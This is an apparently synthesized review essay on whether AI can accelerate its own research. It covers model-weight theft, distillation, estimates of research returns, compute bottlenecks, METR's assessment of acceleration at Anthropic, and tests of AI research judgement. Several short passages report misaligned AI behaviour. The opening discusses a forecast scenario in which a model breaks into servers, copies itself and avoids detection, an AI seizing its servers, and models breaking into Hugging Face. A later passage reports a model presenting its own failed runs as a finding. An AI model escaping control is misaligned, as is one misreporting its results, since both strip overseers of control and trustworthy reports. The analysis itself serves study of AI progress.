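Faster self-improvement makes stealing a model more tempting. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind. If software efficiency doubles every three months, a company six months behind has a quarter of the leader's efficiency, but if it doubles every month, the company has only one sixty-fourth. Stealing the latest model would close that gap at once. But the stolen model would go out of date faster, so the thief would have to keep improving it or keep stealing new ones.

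Thieves could also take a company's research secrets to help train their own models. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, rates protection of these secrets separately from protection of the weights. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect secrets to be much easier to steal than weights, and the theft to be harder to detect, but a thief would still need the chips to train a model. The supplement also considers whether an AI could gain full control of the servers it runs on, in which case the company might no longer control the self-improvement loop.

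In a report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably keep out government hackers. OpenBrain is at level 2 in early 2026 and reaches level 3 by mid-year.

That part of the forecast seems to have been accurate or slightly too optimistic. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarised the report as putting both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put them below it. If either account is right, governments with skilled hackers could probably steal the weights of leading models.

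Events have moved faster than predicted in another respect. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team discovers in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face six months before that date, although breaking in is only part of what Agent-2 might be able to do. The theft is set in February 2027, so it is too early to check that prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that their forecasts were much less certain beyond 2026, and in July 2025 they pushed back by a year and a half their median date for an AI that could do all of a top engineer's programming.

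Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reported in September that three American agencies had accused Chinese companies of distilling leading American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that the agencies counted six such companies, whose targets included Claude, GPT and Gemini.

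Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use. Many of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to reserve their best AI research models for internal use. If companies do this, a rival would have to build its own model or steal the weights, so the company's security would matter even more.

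## Whether research returns and compute can sustain the loop

The software loop accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Nobody can yet measure r for research done entirely by AI, so economists estimate it from years when people did the research. They then ask how much lower r would be if the supply of chips stopped growing.

### Estimating returns from the past

Suppose the software in some field improves by a steady percentage each year while the number of researchers also grows steadily. The extra researchers must be just enough to make up for the growing difficulty. In the growth equation, efficiency grows at the rate δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Since r is λ/β,

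r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every eight months and research effort every twelve, r is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson roughly estimated r for computer algorithms in general. The median algorithm had become about 28% more efficient each year on large datasets, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States had grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They put little trust in this estimate, with good reason, since few programmers invent algorithms.

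Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, has made more careful estimates by fitting the growth equation to the history of particular fields. In 2025 it published new estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI.

| Field | Earlier central estimate of r | Ho and Whitfill's 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | |
| Linear programming (planning with limited resources) | 1.1 | |
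| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.7 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 | |
| Language models | | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but two of the three ranges include values well below it. The third range, for language models, starts just above 1 and has a central estimate of 1.9.

GovAI averages Ho and Whitfill's results and calculates that AI progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress. The time depends on the values of λ and β as well as their ratio. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas duplicated effort would make the pace less than double. If λ were 0.6 and r were the same, the tenfold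 speed-up would take about three years. The estimates are therefore better evidence about whether progress would accelerate than about how soon it would.

### Problems with the estimates

Ho and Whitfill used published papers to measure research effort, but a field also benefits from work done elsewhere. Language models, for example, use shortcuts between the layers of a network that owe much to research on computer vision. Leaving out such work doesn't change the estimate of r if it grew at the same rate as the work they counted. But suppose efficiency doubled three times while the counted effort doubled twice, giving an r of 1.5. If total effort doubled only once, r would be 3, and if it doubled four times, r would be 0.75.

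Another problem is which kind of efficiency to measure. Most estimates use the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can use depends on the computation needed to run the model. GovAI notes that nobody knows whether research brings similar returns for training and running models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore gives most weight to the computation needed to run models. Prices of models that anyone can download suggest that the computation needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science falls by more than two thirds each year. Averaging this estimate with three for training implies that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff at leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year, so r comes to 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. This calculation counts only staff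 as research effort. Counting the companies' chips too would lower r, because their stock of chips grew faster than their staff.

The same paper requires capability to rise fast enough that tasks only people can do don't delay everything else. It starts from METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. It then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling hands AI about 60% of the research work people still have to do. This puts the returns on capability at 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. The weakest assumption is that 96 test tasks, mostly in software, have the same spread of lengths as the work of an AI company.

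Both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49% of the paper's 200,000 simulations. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion almost never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

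The growth equation may not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested it on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas AI could multiply the research workforce many times in months. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

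### Ten times the researchers and the same chips

A company with 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week might add 900 AI researchers but no chips. If every advance takes one researcher and one experiment, 900 researchers have nothing to do and progress is no faster. Economists call such inputs complements. But perhaps the extra researchers can catch mistakes before an experiment starts, or work out some of the results by thinking. Thinking can then make up for the missing chips, so the two are substitutes.

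Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well thinking can replace chips in research. At 0, adding one input doesn't help without more of the other. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go, however much thinking is added. Above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no such limit. The table shows how many times faster research would go if thinking and chips mattered equally at the start. It leaves out duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

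| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

With ten times the researchers, a company would progress at about the same speed whether the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.83 or 1. With a thousand times as many, it would progress three times as fast if the elasticity is 1 than if it is 0.83. Observers might therefore learn little from the early months of a software explosion about when a shortage of chips would stop it.

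In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how the loop depends on the elasticity. If it is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, regardless of the supply of chips. If it is exactly 1, r first has to be multiplied by the share of research that depends on thinking, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. If it is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without help from AI.

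### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If companies buy far more compute per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, then compute can probably replace some of the employees' work.

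Researchers estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute at 2.58, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. At that value, thinking and compute would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of AI models. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need to test ideas at close to full size. The relevant quantity is then the number of such experiments a company has enough compute to run, which they measured by dividing its research compute by the compute it used for training. This time the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

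The answers differ because computing became much cheaper while models became much larger. A unit of computation got cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted spending from staff to computing, as they would if one could replace the other. But the price of an experiment on a nearly full-sized model rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

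Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that is nearly the reverse, with most of the compute going into experiments. A wrong ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did. The assumption especially weakens the second result, because it fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

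### How much a fixed stock of chips lowers r

Ho and Whitfill estimated that about two thirds of research spending went on compute, so they gave compute two thirds of the weight in total research effort. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency for language models in general roughly tripled each year. By this measure, total effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r just below 1.

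That figure still assumes a growing supply of chips. If the supply is fixed and the elasticity is 1, only the third of research effort that comes from thinking can grow, so r falls to about 0.3. The same correction reduces Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models from 1.9 to 0.6, and their other central estimates also fall below 1.

The estimate of r depends heavily on the weight given to thinking relative to compute. Davidson and Houlden guessed a weight of one half, and their middle estimate of r was 1.2. With a weight of one third, it would be 0.8, and progress would slow down. Companies' spending is an uncertain guide to the right weight because it reflects how much they value a little more compute at present, and a company with a million AI researchers might organise its work very differently.

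### Ways around the shortage

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the most detailed reply to the objection about chips. It starts with Epoch's analogy with American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of researchers would make progress only about six times as fast.

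Forethought finds such a low ceiling implausible. In typical studies of this kind, labour per machine varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply research labour many thousands of times. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster. And factories take years to reorganise around a new mix of workers and machines, so estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher elasticity, but fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research within weeks. These are good reasons not to rely on figures from manufacturing, but they don't establish the right figure for AI.

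Forethought's most important argument is that researchers need experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so neither input is fixed. Sceptics reply that companies use more efficient algorithms to build more capable models, so an experiment on a leading model needs as much compute as before.

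Two observations count against the sceptics. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so researchers can sometimes learn about a large model without building one. Forethought also points out that algorithms kept improving over ten years in which the number of nearly full-sized experiments the world could run fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. This is strong evidence against the extreme case in which only full-sized experiments matter. It is weaker evidence against a milder compute bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same decade and could have hidden the effect.

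Eth and Davidson list other ways to save compute. AI researchers could stop an experiment as soon as the result was clear, or compare each result with every earlier one. They could also focus on the software tools around a model, which take little compute to test. Forethought adds that only one approach has to work. If some kinds of research don't need huge experiments, a company short of chips can focus on those.

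A METR experiment published in July 2026 (Cunningham et al.) tested whether AI agents can keep finding improvements as they spend more on the search. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars of a run. This fits the idea that they find the easy gains and then get stuck. But METR drew the agents' progress curve from a single run, and a more capable model might get further.

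Some gains may also depend on a growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms made training about 2.5 times as efficient a year for leading models, but only about 1.5 times for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern,

capability = training compute × the smaller of A and training compute

Better algorithms then help only until A equals the amount of training compute, after which the company needs more chips to make further progress. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their employers were building ever larger ones. If chips were scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a small scale, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

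Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of chips would slow an explosion only in its later stages. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software within a year, with no new hardware. Software could still speed up a great deal without a gain that large.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to decide exactly how people, AI and chips combine. They work out *S*, the effect of a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency on the speed of further progress, by adding up every route the effect can take. In their basic model there are two. Better algorithms directly make the next improvement harder or easier to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. To find the strength of the second route, they multiply the effects of its steps. This gives

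*S* = *a* + *b* × *c* × *d*

where

- *a* is the direct effect of efficiency on the speed of progress,
- *b* is the effect of research effort on that speed,
- *c* is the effect of AI capability on research effort, and
- *d* is the effect of efficiency on AI capability.

Each is the percentage change that follows from a 1% increase. As long as *a* is below 1, the condition for acceleration, *S* > 1, can be written as

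*b*/(1 − *a*) × *c* × *d* > 1

The first factor is r. In Jones's equation *a* is 1 − β and *b* is λ, which gives λ/β as before.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into this formula as far as they could. They took both algorithmic efficiency and total research effort to be tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Scores have risen by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect.

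They had almost no direct evidence about *c*, the remaining parameter, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With r at 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. Since a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research about 15% more productive.

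The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain works out at about 9% a point, compounded.

Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit, and when experiments also need chips, making people four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold. The staff were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so their estimate corresponds only loosely to Opus 4.8's score.

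But 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point has probably added more than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by 3% each, the last eight would have had to add about 15.5% each to make the total fourfold, and the loop would already be past the threshold. No one has the data to distinguish this from a steady 9%, and METR's later estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress doesn't show which is right.

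The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. When researchers count everything from training to the tools around a model, their estimates of how fast algorithms improve go up to ten times a year. At that rate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, r is lower and the threshold is higher. At an r of 0.5, the threshold would be about 31%.

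They conclude that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration but might do so in the near future. The first claim depends on r being close to 1, while the second requires only that better models keep adding more to research than earlier ones did. The calculation leaves out the loop through revenue and chips, which might make up for a weak software loop.

### The missing measurements

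Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and experiments would now teach them more. One experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how many useful improvements they found. Another would test whether algorithms discovered on small models still work on large ones. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much progress has come from better data instead of better algorithms, since AI might find good data harder to produce than good algorithms. Few organisations could run the largest of these tests, because checking an idea at full size takes as much compute as training a leading model.

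Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A company could run the first experiment with AI researchers in place of people, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone achieved almost nothing, compute would be a serious bottleneck.

Other important numbers probably already exist in the companies' own records.

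| Question | Evidence in 2026 | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are algorithms improving? | Estimates from 3 to 10 times a year, with little known about training compute since 2024 | The compute used to train and run recent models |
| How do companies divide their research budgets? | Rough figures for staff and experiments, almost none for running AI researchers | Yearly spending on each |
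| How much does a better model add to research? | Mostly surveys of staff | Trials that give some researchers a better model than others |

The first two would give a much better estimate of r, and the third would replace the 9% figure with a measurement. All three would have to be repeated, because r could fall as the easier ideas run out, while the benefit from each new model could rise. GovAI wants governments to consider making companies report such figures to officials and independent auditors. It says existing rules either don't adequately cover the AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify which numbers to report.

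## What the record inside AI companies shows so far

In 2026 Anthropic let METR study many of its internal records, including some of the figures that economists had lacked. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Such a doubling might be the start of an intelligence explosion, but it might also be a single lasting improvement in how researchers work.

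### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered models that Anthropic had not released, but METR did not try those models itself.

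The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. If Anthropic's index has a similar scale to Epoch's, where a doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, the company's models used to improve each year by as much as if training compute had grown tenfold. They now improve by as much as if it had grown nearly ninetyfold.

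The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the test tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR therefore based its overall judgement partly on other evidence, and said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

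When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. But the 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and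 that with AI they tried far more ideas.

That evidence shows AI helping human researchers rather than doing research without them. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR said the company redacted most of the evidence that had informed METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which economists need to estimate r. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment,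 but readers cannot verify it.

METR had some independence. It took no compensation beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it controlled its own methods and conclusions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### Anthropic's threshold

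Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly caused the difference.

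In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. In May, it said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey too small and too coarse to reveal much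 about the risk.

Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Her conclusion is less certain than METR's estimate. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past, but METR compared it with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic.

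### Why more code does not mean faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included.

The amount of code per engineer has risen even more sharply. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's October article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported that the company's share filing put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures count code in the same way, the amount rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. METR found no speedup in research close to that, which suggests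 that the amount of code is a poor measure of research speed.

The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress because an AI can write more lines than a task needs, and because staff now ask for work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they weren't equivalent to four years of research.

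Programming is also only part of research. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, an AI that does it instantly can at most double the researcher's output.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold rise in code is still evidence about research output. If every research result needed a fixed amount of code, an engineer in that example could only have doubled their code. Researchers may be using code that is now easy to produce in place of other work, for instance by testing an idea instead of thinking about it for a day. In a simple model where programming always accounts for half the value of research inputs, eight times the code would produce the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa tried several standard models, and all of them implied that each researcher's output more than doubled.

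Kwa had to assume that each line of code was as useful as before 2025, and some METR colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The third-quarter figure somewhat supports them. In the same simple model, 45 times the code would mean almost seven times as much research. Either much of the extra code was less useful, or researchers were producing more ideas than they had chips to test.

Surveys have a similar problem. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work in October 2026. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can feel much faster while the company still waits for its training runs to finish. In a survey METR published in May, respondents typically said AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

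A controlled trial would be more convincing, but the evidence from such trials is old. In early 2025, METR found that programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. METR thinks programmers are probably faster with AI now, but its attempt to repeat the trial produced only very weak evidence. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

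Anthropic estimates the share of research that Claude leads with no more than high-level supervision, which is a more relevant measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the figure depends on whether they can accurately judge Claude's contribution.

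Even if this share is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads the less important projects. The share's rise from under 1% in six months is more informative than its level, because it suggests that AI is moving beyond programming into the work that would otherwise limit the speed-up.

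### Choosing what to try

Much of that remaining work involves judging which problem to study, which experiment to run, and which result to believe. If AI cannot do this, making programming even faster will eventually stop helping.

AI has become very good at research when somebody else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

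Anthropic has also given agents a more open-ended problem, which was to find out how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The company measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

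Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement in real research. The company found 129 points where one of its researchers had made a poor choice, then asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. The results suggest that newer models choose better than older ones, although the difference is only about 17 cases. They do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

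In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI with people more directly. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so programming skill could not affect the result. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models at that time were about a quarter to a third as efficient as the experts.

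This matters for the dispute about chips because a company with a fixed stock of them can do more research if AI learns as much from one experiment as an expert learns from two. Human judgement has never improved fast enough to double every three months. But eight tasks are a small sample, and it could include only tasks with outcomes that somebody could score.

Epoch AI got a much less impressive result when it tested models on its own work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and that none of six models met it on any task in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts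 and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 26%, since Anthropic's own models did the rating.

An earlier round of the test shows how poor judgement can spoil competent work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave other models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who built on that finding would have wasted further experiments.

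The results of TasteVal and Epoch's test are compatible if AI judges well when it has a clear goal but badly when it has to decide what is worth finding out. AI companies have many clear goals, such as a lower error rate or a shorter training run, so AI could speed up much of their research before it met Epoch's standard. AI is also getting closer to that standard. In October, the best models scored 65%, and the researchers had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

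Epoch's test also casts doubt on METR's main measure. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index, but they were 17 points apart on real work. Models' scores on such an index can therefore rise twice as fast without their usefulness in research also rising twice as fast.

### A one-time gain or an explosion

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment with another explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, probably because of a new method of training them to reason through problems, since AI agents were then too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about the same factor. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of the same method a year later.

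On this account, each company sped up once, and no feedback loop is needed to explain either speedup. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It disagrees about why Anthropic was still improving so quickly a year later, but could not publish much of its evidence on that point.

Figures for the whole industry can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so combined growth can speed up just because Anthropic makes up more of the total, even if neither company grows faster than before.

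Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with the same pace before and after it. The scores of the unreleased models kept rising quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a return to the old pace. However, dprkay found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Part of the apparent doubling may therefore be a one-time gain and part a lasting speedup.

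Even a lasting speedup would not be an explosion. If AI had taken over most programming and could do little else, research would stay faster than before but would not keep speeding up. The table shows how three possibilities, all starting with the same doubling, would look on Anthropic's index.

| Points gained | Before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump, then the old pace | 15 | 29 | 15 | 15 |
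| A lasting move to a faster pace | 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| The pace rises 1.9-fold every year | 15 | 29 | 55 | 105 |

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting a straight line, a line with one bend, and several steepening curves to the same scores. One fast year of data cannot show whether the acceleration will compound, because a bent line and a steepening curve can be almost identical over a short period.

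A second speed-up would be the most useful evidence. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay level or fall back once the new training method has given most of its benefit. If AI is driving progress, the pace should rise again some months after each stronger model goes into use inside the company. OpenAI has already had its speed-up from training models to reason, so another speed-up there without a new method to explain it would suggest that AI help was responsible.

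Even a second speed-up would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because AI companies keep adding staff and chips. Researchers would have to show that progress had sped up by more than those additions explain, or that each new model raises research effort enough to pass a threshold like the 15% per point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz reports at least 1.5 in late September, then about 1.7, and finally METR's 1.9. But the estimates came only weeks apart, which is too little time for one model to have helped build the next, and the last increase came from adding newer internal models to the data. The figures do count against forecasts of a weaker effect, such as Greenblatt's prediction of a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

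A second speed-up may also be hard to see. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's models already solve most of the tasks in many of its tests, so an acceleration could look like a slowdown unless researchers keep making harder tests. METR has therefore also tried counting the discoveries that people make with AI.

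## What AI can already do in security without an explosion

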